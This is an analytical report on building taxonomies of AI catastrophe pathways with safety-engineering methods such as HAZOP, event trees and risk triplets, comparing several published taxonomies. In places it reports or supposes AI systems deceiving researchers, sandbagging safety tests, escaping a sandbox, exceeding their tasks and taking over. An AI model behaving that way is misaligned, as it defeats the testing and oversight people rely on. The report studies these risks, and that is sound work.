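# Building and testing taxonomies of AI catastrophe pathways with hazard identification methods from safety engineering

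## Hazards, pathways and the purposes of a taxonomy

A taxonomy of AI catastrophe pathways sorts the ways in which artificial intelligence could lead to mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Most such taxonomies started as lists of dangers that were judged important or taken from earlier lists. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed about a dozen of these overviews and found both their coverage and their categories "fairly subjective". Engineers who build chemical plants also have to foresee accidents that have not happened yet, and they use set procedures to do it. In one of these, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a design part by part with a fixed list of prompt words. It is an open question whether such procedures can make taxonomies of AI catastrophe more complete,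 less repetitive and more useful for setting priorities. Answering it requires a few terms, most of them from engineering.

### The vocabulary, on a tank of petrol

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide to writing about safety shared by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. A full petrol tank, for example, is a hazard even when nothing has gone wrong. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a large hazard can carry a small risk if people guard it well.

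An accident begins when some event releases the hazard. In chemical engineering, AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines this initiating event, also called a *triggering event*, as the operating error, mechanical failure or outside event that starts an accident and marks the change from a normal to an abnormal situation. Intermediate events then help the accident progress or hold it back. AIChE (2024) calls the whole series, up to the undesirable outcome, an incident sequence. Other engineers call it a scenario, and this report uses *pathway*. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define it as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. They want each chain to include the hazard, the conditions around it, the events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm.

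The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, illustrates how a hazard leads to harm. On the night of 10 December, Tank 912 was filling with petrol from a pipeline. According to the regulators' account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, two devices guarded against an overflow. A gauge showed the level in the control room and fed three alarms, and a separate switch, set higher, should have shut the pipeline valves automatically. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck below the alarm levels, so no alarm sounded as the petrol kept rising. The switch also failed, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to stop tampering. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after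 six o'clock, probably because a fire pump sparked as it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people and killed nobody. The fire lasted five days, and fuel and firefighting foam got into the groundwater.

The petrol was the hazard and the sticking gauge was the triggering event. The failed switch, the overflow, the cloud and the spark were intermediate events, and the injuries and pollution were the harm. An analyst could just as reasonably start the chain in August 2005, when the gauge began to stick after a service, because the definitions don't specify which event comes first.

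Buncefield was Britain's largest peacetime fire, but it was far smaller than what AI researchers call a *catastrophe*. Chin uses the word to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential catastrophe is narrower. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

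A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with a stated rule for placing each pathway in one or more of them. An *ad hoc list* is a list of risks compiled by judgement, with no stated procedure for generating the entries. A taxonomy can be built from an ad hoc list, since an author may compile the entries by judgement and then sort them by a clear rule.

### A release decision

For the AI example, suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it can break into well-protected computer systems. The company decides in advance that it will release the model with ordinary safeguards if it scores below a set threshold, and hold it back or add stronger safeguards first if it scores above. Testers run the model on a set of tasks and report the result, and managers act on it.

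Companies make decisions this way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated at that level, and the rating required OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised press reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

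In those cases the tests stopped or changed a release. The pathway of interest begins with a test that understates what the model can do, which can happen without bad faith. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. The company then releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Touzet and colleagues sketch what could follow as an event tree, a diagram that forks at each step where things can go well or badly. Here the forks are whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes run from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. Their tree begins with the release, so starting at the test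 adds the step at which somebody could still have stopped the chain of events.

| | Overfilling tank | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Petrol in the tank | A model able to break into well-protected systems |
| Triggering event | The gauge sticks | The test understates the model's ability |
| Intermediate events | The switch fails; petrol overflows; vapour meets a spark | The company releases the model; attackers adapt it; defences miss the attack |
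| Harm | Injuries, fire, polluted groundwater | Widespread power failure and the deaths that follow |

In both columns, an instrument reads too low and a dangerous process continues. The analogy is limited because a model that tries to deceive its testers may lower its own score, whereas petrol cannot interfere with a gauge.

Some researchers would dispute calling the model's ability the hazard. Chin calls it the hazard because an ability such as biological design can serve medicine as well as weapons, but admits that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. Ziosi and colleagues criticize company safety frameworks for focusing mostly on what models can and tend to do, and less on how people access them and what people connect them to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the harder question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any AI system,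 or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming. Team members who disagree on this will list different hazards for the same system.

### Why the matter is practical, and how AI differs from a plant

During 2026 the prospect of AI catastrophe began to change what companies do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such an escape is a *precursor*, a real event that contains the early steps of a pathway without its final harm. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. At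 the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so most of the available evidence comes from precursors. Regulators of older industries can state tolerable risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are proxies for risk and do not measure it. Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. By contrast, the Buncefield investigators concluded that the accident had confirmed principles the industry already knew and had taught them nothing new about preventing major accidents.

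AI systems also keep changing while people study them, whereas petrol behaves as it did decades ago. By Gangwar's account, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026, released two more models later that month and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. An analysis of any one of them could be out of date within weeks. Industrial plants change too. The amount of fuel passing through Buncefield had grown before the accident, which put more pressure on the staff. Although the accident pathway was familiar, the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from the knowledge of the time.

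### Naming a pathway by cause, event or harm

In everyday safety language, people name dangers in several ways. The IEC, which standardises electrical terms, notes in its vocabulary that English speakers qualify the word "hazard" by either its origin or the harm they expect. Taxonomies also mix causes, events and harms. An official could correctly file Buncefield under instrument failure (a cause), vapour cloud explosion (an event), or injury and water pollution (harms). The release pathway likewise fits under "faulty safety testing", "AI-enabled cyberattack" and "collapse of infrastructure".

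Cause is the hardest of these bases to define, because each cause has causes of its own. A diagram of the Buncefield accident by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) shows a gauge that stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks, a maintenance firm that did not understand the switch, and an operating company with no operations staff of its own. The COMAH Competent Authority separates the immediate cause, the failure of the gauge and the switch, from root causes in the management of the site. A taxonomy based on cause therefore needs a rule for how far back to trace causes.

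Sorting by event groups pathways that pass through the same event. Engineers draw this as a bow-tie diagram, with one critical event in the centre, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues put "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" at the centre of theirs. But some pathways have no single critical event. Chin's example is the carbon emissions of data centres, which do damage continuously.

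Categories can overlap when a taxonomy classifies risks on several bases at once. Chin discusses six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Environmental risk is named after the harm, while geopolitical risk is named after the hazard, a destabilised world. In Chin's model of CBRN risk, the central event is the release of a weapon. In the model of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, causing human extinction. A plague that an AI makes and spreads is thus a CBRN event with a loss-of-control cause. Chin separates the two risks by tying CBRN risk to deliberate misuse by humans, but a reader who sees only the headings could file the plague under either or both.

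Whether a taxonomy should group pathways by cause or by harm depends on who has to act. Developers and test teams will tend to want causes, and emergency planners will want harms. A padlock on the switch would have helped against only one cause of overflow, whereas the retaining wall around the tank, had it held, would have kept the spilled liquid on the site whatever the cause. Similarly, better testing removes only the pathways that involve a bad test, while backup power in hospitals helps in any blackout.

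### Three aims that pull against each other

A good taxonomy leaves nothing important out, counts nothing twice and helps people decide what to work on. It can leave something out without anyone noticing. For example, a taxonomy of every mistake a company could make in a release decision has no place for a model that escapes during internal testing, because no release occurred. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages that need separate protections. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work which warns that, although taxonomies can reduce blind spots, they can also give a misleading sense of completeness where data are missing.

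Double counting matters when an analyst adds up the categories. Bales observes that a harm can always be split more finely, into disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday, so the number of categories does not indicate the amount of danger. Interactions between harms can also cause double counting. Suppose that disinformation alone would do 2 units of harm and cyberattacks alone would do 3, but together they would do 9 because a frightened public no longer believes official advice. The extra 4 units belong to neither category, and an analyst who enters them under both gets a total of 13 instead of 9.

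Touzet and colleagues want to use pathways to prioritize limited effort, starting with the pathways likely to contribute most to the overall risk.

An invented example shows how these aims conflict. A company has found ten pathways from its release decisions to a disastrous power failure. Six involve a faulty test, six involve managers who release a model under commercial pressure, and two of these pathways involve both. If the company files each pathway under every cause that applies, the head of testing and the head of management each see all six that concern them, but the category totals add up to twelve. If it files each pathway only under the earliest failure, and the faulty test came first in the two shared cases, the totals add up to ten, but the head of management sees only four pathways and may give the problem too little attention. Sorting by harm would put all ten under "power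 failure", which omits nothing and avoids double counting but doesn't show either of them what to fix. An "other" category would cover an eleventh pathway that nobody had thought of, but the company couldn't tell from the category what to do about it.

Finer categories do not avoid this problem. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether one AI agent or many cause it. Six dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 possible combinations. Chin uses the dimensions to describe six risks and does not propose a category for every combination. A full grid would classify many pathways precisely, but anyone using it to allocate a budget would have to divide the money among 192 categories.

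## How existing taxonomies of AI catastrophe were made

Taxonomies of AI catastrophe that share most of their headings can be made in quite different ways. An author may write down the dangers that come to mind, collect other people's lists, or cross two attributes and look for an entry for each combination. Readers can't tell from the headings alone how hard anyone searched for what is missing. It therefore helps to ask which step in making each taxonomy, if any, could have turned up a pathway that its authors had not already thought of.

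### Lists from judgement

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four sources. *Malicious use* covers people who set out to do harm, for example by making a pathogen with an AI's help. *AI race* covers competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. *Organizational risks* are accidents and failures inside the institutions that build AI, such as the leak or theft of a model, or managers suppressing their staff's concerns. *Rogue AIs* are systems that escape human control because they pursue flawed goals, drift from their original ones, seek power or deceive people. For each source, the paper describes specific hazards, tells an invented story, suggests precautions and describes a future in which people manage the risk well. Hendrycks and his colleagues wrote for a wide audience and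 wanted to bring together a literature scattered across many narrower papers.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes no search for hazards, and its taxonomy rests on an ad hoc list. It matches its four sources of risk to four types of cause (intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal), which gives readers a rough rule for classifying new pathways. The chapter on malicious use acknowledges that its examples are only those its writers can foresee.

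When a taxonomy doesn't explain how its risks were chosen, it is hard to tell why one is missing. Chin counts the carbon emissions of data centres among six catastrophic risks, but the summary by Hendrycks and colleagues does not mention them. Hendrycks and colleagues may have judged emissions too small a danger to include, or may never have considered them. Only an outside critic is likely to notice such a gap.

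The four sources also overlap in practice. In the release example, the poor test is an organizational failure, the commercial pressure to release is part of the AI race, and the attackers are malicious users. If the model lowered its own score to get past the testers, it also counts as a rogue AI.

Later lists often draw on earlier ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It takes its catastrophic risks from hypotheses already in the literature and refers readers to Hendrycks and colleagues for a related list. Its own list includes seizure of world power by whoever controls an obedient AGI, and wars that nations start to stop a rival from getting one. Borrowing risks this way is sensible in a policy argument, but it makes agreement between two such lists weak evidence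 that they cover everything.

### Collecting other people's lists

Reading all the other authors is the obvious way to find what one author missed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) did this more thoroughly than anyone else in *The AI Risk Repository*. The repository is a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It covers all kinds of AI risk, from plagiarism to pandemics, so only part of it concerns catastrophes.

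The team registered its plan in April 2024. It searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven servers for unpublished papers, looking for titles and abstracts that combined a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a word such as "risk" or "hazard". The search and later additions produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened them with ASReview, a program that uses the reviewers' earlier choices to rank the remaining papers by likely relevance. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and certain other conditions were met, which left 9,343 records unscreened.

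One of those conditions was that four important papers the team already knew had all turned up. Three had, but the program had ranked the fourth several thousand records further down. The reviewers switched to a different model, which ranked the missing paper in its first two records. The check worked because the team knew which paper to look for. An equally relevant paper the team had never heard of could still be among the unread records.

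The database search yielded 21 usable documents. Following citations backwards and forwards added 13 more, and experts suggested another 9, for a total of 43. A keyword search alone would have missed more than half of this first collection.

The team also excluded work in languages other than English, work on a single industry and work on a single category of risk. It added the last exclusion after registering the plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. That exclusion would rule out a detailed study of AI and biological weapons, however many pathways the study contained.

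Five authors then copied out the risks in the original wording. The team sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers pick an existing taxonomy, try to place a sample of the collected risks in it, change the categories where risks don't fit, and repeat until every relevant risk fits. The team did this twice, because some of their sources classified risks by cause and others by harm.

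The first result, the *causal taxonomy*, is based on a grid by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and went through three rounds of revision. Coders record whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each attribute has an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear.

The second, the *domain taxonomy*, started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. The risks that most often did not fit these areas were failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance among developers. The revised version has seven domains with 24 subdomains. Most catastrophe pathways would go into a handful of the subdomains, such as "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and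 mass harm", "competitive dynamics" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A risk can belong to several domains, but the coders filed each under the single most relevant one. The release pathway, for example, could plausibly go under cyberattacks, competition or "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The repository now holds 1,725 categories from 74 documents, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures. Some authors divide risks more finely than others, and the database keeps each author's categories even when they describe the same danger, so the increase does not mean that researchers have discovered nearly a thousand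 new dangers since 2024. In April 2025, for example, the team added nine frameworks and got about 600 categories from them, or 67 each, whereas the original 43 frameworks had averaged 18.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is most useful for finding gaps in any one list. The frameworks it collects cover an average of 8 of its 24 risk subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. When the first version came out, MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. Only 7% of the documents discuss risks from many AI agents interacting. Anyone drafting a new list can compare it with the subdomains to see what others have included.

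The comparison can't reveal a pathway that every source has missed, because the coders change a category only when a risk in the database doesn't fit, and the database contains only risks that the sources mention. The synthesis's exclusions may add a few more gaps.

All 74 documents are much more likely to omit the same pathway if their authors copied from one another than if they worked independently. Suppose each author had a 10% chance of thinking of a certain pathway. If they all worked independently, the chance that all 74 would omit it is 0.9⁷⁴, or about 1 in 2,400. If 73 of them copied the first, the chance is 90%, because it depends only on whether the first author missed the pathway.

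The real sources fall between these extremes, and there are signs of a good deal of copying. Chin selected risks largely because the literature commonly discusses them. The December 2025 update then added Chin's paper to the repository, where it counts as one more document discussing those risks. Yampolskiy's grid is a source in the repository and also supplied the first draft of the causal taxonomy. This isn't a fault in the coding, but it means the 74 documents contain much less independent searching than 74 separate searches would.

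### Grids of attributes

A grid at least includes combinations its author might not otherwise have considered. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous in a grid of two stages by four causes, which makes eight boxes. The examples below are all from that paper.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
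| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals that clash with human values | Scientists extract an AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A "seed" AI improves itself and abandons its rules |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the goal of a system built to cure cancer | A user gives a badly considered order | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | An AI passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

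Filling in a grid can lead an author to dangers that few people would list first. In the box for "environment, before deployment", Yampolskiy put a program hidden in a radio signal from space, uploaded animal minds, and the results of running junk DNA as computer code. Having a box to fill encourages this kind of search, but it can't guarantee that the dangers found are worth worrying about. Once the box has an entry, the grid gives no reason to look for a second.

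The categories also overlap. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems fit several of them and says he put each where it was most likely to occur. He finds the line between the two stages so blurred for a self-improving AI that he suggests dividing its history at the point where it surpasses human intelligence instead. A malicious designer can also build in any of the other defects deliberately, so the first column can include much of what is in the others.

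A grid covers only what falls under the question that defines it. Yampolskiy's grid classifies how an AI became dangerous. In the release example, the model was already dangerous, and a bad test allowed its release. The grid has a category for the origin of the model's hacking ability and one for an AI that deliberately fools its testers, but none for honest testers who gave the model too little computing time.

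Chin's approach has seven dimensions in place of two:

- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- *Entity*: whether humans, AIs or both are responsible.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent or several are involved.
- *Linearity*: whether events follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascades.
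- *Reach*: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

Chin took most of these dimensions from earlier work and used them to describe risks that were already being discussed. Chin included CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because the leading AI companies test for the relevant capabilities. Chin also included gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk because experts increasingly find them credible and because each has a different combination of attributes.

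After describing each risk, Chin models a pathway for it. The model names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and a flowchart shows the steps between them. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, capable AIs spread through the economy and displace human labour until people can no longer earn enough to meet their basic needs. Chin also gives a historical parallel for each model. The parallel for CBRN weapons is the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Readers can see where someone might intervene in a concrete pathway, which they can't do with a category alone. But Chin models only one main scenario per risk and says that there may be other plausible ones.

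Chin says that the six risks are not exhaustive, and the dimensions could also have been used to search for missing ones, by checking each column of the summary table for values that never appear. None of the six risks has the value "incompetent", meaning that the AI fails at its job; each is either "competent" or "variable". So a catastrophe from plain malfunction has no entry of its own. For example, an AI that runs a continent's power grid might misread a fault and shut the grid down in midwinter, without anyone attacking anything or any AI seeking power.

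A search like that depends on the risks being labelled correctly. Chin labels the competency and the order of gradual loss of control "variable" in the text, but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Some boxes may therefore look empty only because a risk was mislabelled.

### A tree of questions

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that Yampolskiy's grid leaves a gap because it presumes that an AI's creators share a single intention. When systems from many companies interact, there may be no such intention to classify. Yampolskiy does remark that a group of AIs can be dangerous even if each member is safe, but he lists this among the dangers that arise "independently, after deployment", and the grid has no column that would lead an author to look for other dangers of this kind.

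Their alternative is a decision tree, which begins from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a whole society. The analyst then works through up to five questions, stopping at the first "no":

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*. A leak from a laboratory is one example.
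3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*, in which the creators accept harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*.

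Critch and Russell claim that their six types are exhaustive, using an argument borrowed from engineering. In a fault tree, an engineer puts the accident to be avoided at the root and divides the circumstances at each branch. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, as the answers to a yes-or-no question do, then the ends of the tree must cover all the cases. They also describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types fail to cover everything.

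They know that an exhaustive taxonomy is easy to make. They note that dividing all AI harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but useless. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

TASRA arguably exposed a gap in earlier research on large-scale AI risk, most of which had concentrated on a single misaligned system. The first question in its taxonomy leads to cases with no single system and nobody in charge. One real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars of share value. The paper also describes a hypothetical "production web", in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors and increasingly trade with other automated companies, until together they can run without any people.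 Even if no participant intends it, the companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen after people have lost the ability to stop them.

The tree is less helpful within a type. The question "did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?" doesn't help an analyst work out what could go wrong with a product whose makers thought it was safe. Critch and Russell filled the types with stories they imagined, and Hendrycks and colleagues also imagined theirs.

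The release example can also fit more than one type. If the company expected its model to have a large impact and trusted the low test score, the power failure is Type 3. If the managers suspected that the score was wrong and released the model anyway, it is Type 4. But criminals adapted the model before using it, and if that makes them its creators, the power failure is Type 5. The five questions include no rule for who counts as a creator, so an analyst has to add one.

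### Lists that regulators fix

The European Union drew up its list through consultation and drafting. Its AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the final text from July 2025, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts describe nine months of work, several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts, and some difficult trade-offs.

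The Code names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A fixed list has an advantage over the other kinds because it requires even a company that considers loss of control far-fetched to address it, and lets regulators compare what different companies have done.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also search for risks themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they commit to following a structured process to identify their model's systemic risks and then developing scenarios for each one. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company compiles a list of risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code also describes features that distinguish systemic risks, which Chin says include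 speed, a tendency to cascade and difficulty of reversal.

The five types describe what could be harmed, so the analyst has to work backwards to the causes. Together they cover practically any catastrophe, but "public safety" doesn't specify how an AI might endanger it. A company could fill in the list after an afternoon of brainstorming or after months of something like a HAZOP, and its choice will affect how many missing pathways it finds.

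Omissions can still be caught later in two ways. Companies must keep assessing a model throughout its life and take serious incidents into account, so they can add a danger they hadn't foreseen to the analysis after it has done some damage. The EU can also revise the Code. The drafters asked the European Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. Two years is a long time between reviews, since a company can release several models in a month. The drafters also worried that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

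### The case for the ad hoc list

People chose the entries in all of these taxonomies by judgement. Yampolskiy thought up examples for his categories, and Critch and Russell thought up stories for their types. Chin picked well-known risks, and Slattery and colleagues collected risks that others had already described. The structures helped with sorting and sometimes revealed gaps, but somebody still had to imagine what might fill them. The more systematic taxonomies also draw heavily on ad hoc lists, which is a good reason not to dismiss those lists.

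A few experts can also write a useful list in a day, whereas the repository's team took about four months to go from its search to a first release.

Expert judgement has a respectable record here too. In June 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues warned, without using guidewords or a grid, that AIs might deceive people and appear to be under control when they weren't. Three years later, press reports described GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive OpenAI's researchers. We can't judge their record from one success, because a fair test would also count the dangers they missed. People still find their list useful, though. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 review by Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, sets it out alongside TASRA and the repository.

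The strongest argument for ad hoc lists is that they don't require a settled description of the system. A HAZOP team has to divide a design into parts and know what each part is supposed to do. That is feasible for a company's release process, which has steps, documents and people responsible for them. It is much harder for an arms race between nations, which nobody designed, or for a superintelligent AI that doesn't exist yet. An expert doesn't need a diagram of the world economy to predict correctly that competition will tempt companies to cut corners on safety.

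The expert can't say when the list is finished. People usually stop when they run out of ideas, but that may only mean they are tired or all think alike. Other industries have faced this problem, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, were early to urge AI companies to learn from them. Starting from an international standard on risk assessment, they reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended ten to varying degrees.

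Three of the ten techniques are for identifying risks. In *scenario analysis*, people develop possible futures and examine each for dangers. In the *fishbone method*, they start from a harm and repeatedly ask why it might happen, drawing the answers as branches off a central spine. The third is using taxonomies, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend because sorting known risks can reveal others. They advise companies to combine several techniques and warn that even all ten would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

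Koessler and Schuett did not include HAZOP among their ten techniques, though they note that Zendel and colleagues had adapted it to AI in 2015. They excluded techniques designed to assess hardware reliability, and favoured those that handle complex interactions and bring together many people's views.

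## What complete and non-overlapping mean for a set of pathways

Experts who list dangers until they run out of ideas can't say whether their list is complete, partly because it is unclear what a complete list would be. Risk analysts argued about this in the 1970s, after a large American study estimated the odds of a nuclear reactor accident from a list of accident sequences. The definitions that came out of that argument apply fairly directly to AI, but the analysts' answer to the main objection applies less well.

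### Risk as a set of triplets

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) split the question "What is the risk?" into what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* forms a triplet with its probability *p* and amount of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

Suppose an analyst lists three possible results of releasing the AI model that can break into well-protected systems. The figures are invented.

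| Scenario | Probability within a year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | 0.1 | 10 | 0.111 |
| Regional blackout | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| National grid collapse | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The analyst gets the last column by adding up the probabilities from the bottom row upward. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against deaths a risk curve. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence", which here gives 1, 10 and 100 expected deaths, or 111 in total. By that measure the release is as risky as an activity that kills exactly 111 people every year, although only the release could kill 100,000 at once.

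Analysts have since used the definition for catastrophes with little or no historical record. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adopts it and adds a time horizon. The table above also needs one, because a probability of 0.001 over a year is a greater risk than the same probability over a century.

Each line of the table is a category. Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. They ask in a footnote that the categories be mutually exclusive, and the last column shows why. If every national collapse starts as a regional blackout, and the analyst counted those cases on both lines, the chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 0.010, not 0.011.

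In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c" to the formula, for "complete", and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". The qualification is needed because there are infinitely many possible futures. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) point out in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* that the chance of any single scenario matching the future exactly is zero. Only a set of similar futures can have a useful probability, so an analyst has to divide infinitely many futures into a finite number of categories. If the division leaves no future out and puts none in two categories, mathematicians call it a *partition*.

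### Different methods give different lists

An analyst can partition the same futures in many ways, and the search method affects which partition they end up with. Kaplan advises starting with the "as-planned" scenario, S₀, in which everything goes right. Whatever goes wrong is then a departure from S₀. The analyst can draw an *event tree* of what might follow each initiating event, draw a *fault tree* from a harm back to its possible causes, or start from a state in the middle and draw both. Kaplan also recommends Anticipatory Failure Determination, a Russian technique in which the analyst asks how to make the system fail on purpose. Even with these aids, Kaplan called finding scenarios "part science and a large part art".

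Branches from two event trees can lead to the same end state. For example, a test that understates a model's ability and a thief who copies the model could both lead to the same blackout. An analyst can correctly count these as two scenarios when sorting by initiating event, or as one when sorting by end state.

This was awkward for the 1981 definition, because if risk *is* the set of triplets, two analysts who use different methods on one reactor have described two different risks. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, removed the particular list from the definition. (The theory of scenario structuring is their name for the part of risk assessment that deals with finding scenarios.) They treat any list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios, which depends on the problem, not on the method.

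They considered the difficulty conceptual and saw no problem in practice. But the change matters a good deal for judging a taxonomy, because a list meant to approximate a true set of scenarios can be wrong by leaving some out. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick had started from the idea that a table of all the scenarios "we can think of" is the risk. Taken literally, that means a pathway nobody has thought of doesn't count as missing.

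### A category for everything else

The American study was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it took three years, cost $3 million, and improved greatly on earlier work with fault trees. But the data were limited, and the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities so confidently that it hid their uncertainty.

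Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of risk analysis, who argues that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite. The critic will never trust the results, however careful the work, because of the scenarios nobody has thought of.

They agreed that this was a valid point about risk analysis but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors. The alternatives to reactors also carry risks, and any list of those will be incomplete too. This is a fair reply to someone who applies the objection to only one option, but it doesn't show that the lists are equally incomplete. A company choosing between a new AI model and one that millions of people have used for two years has an incomplete list of risks for each, but it has much more reason to worry about the new one.

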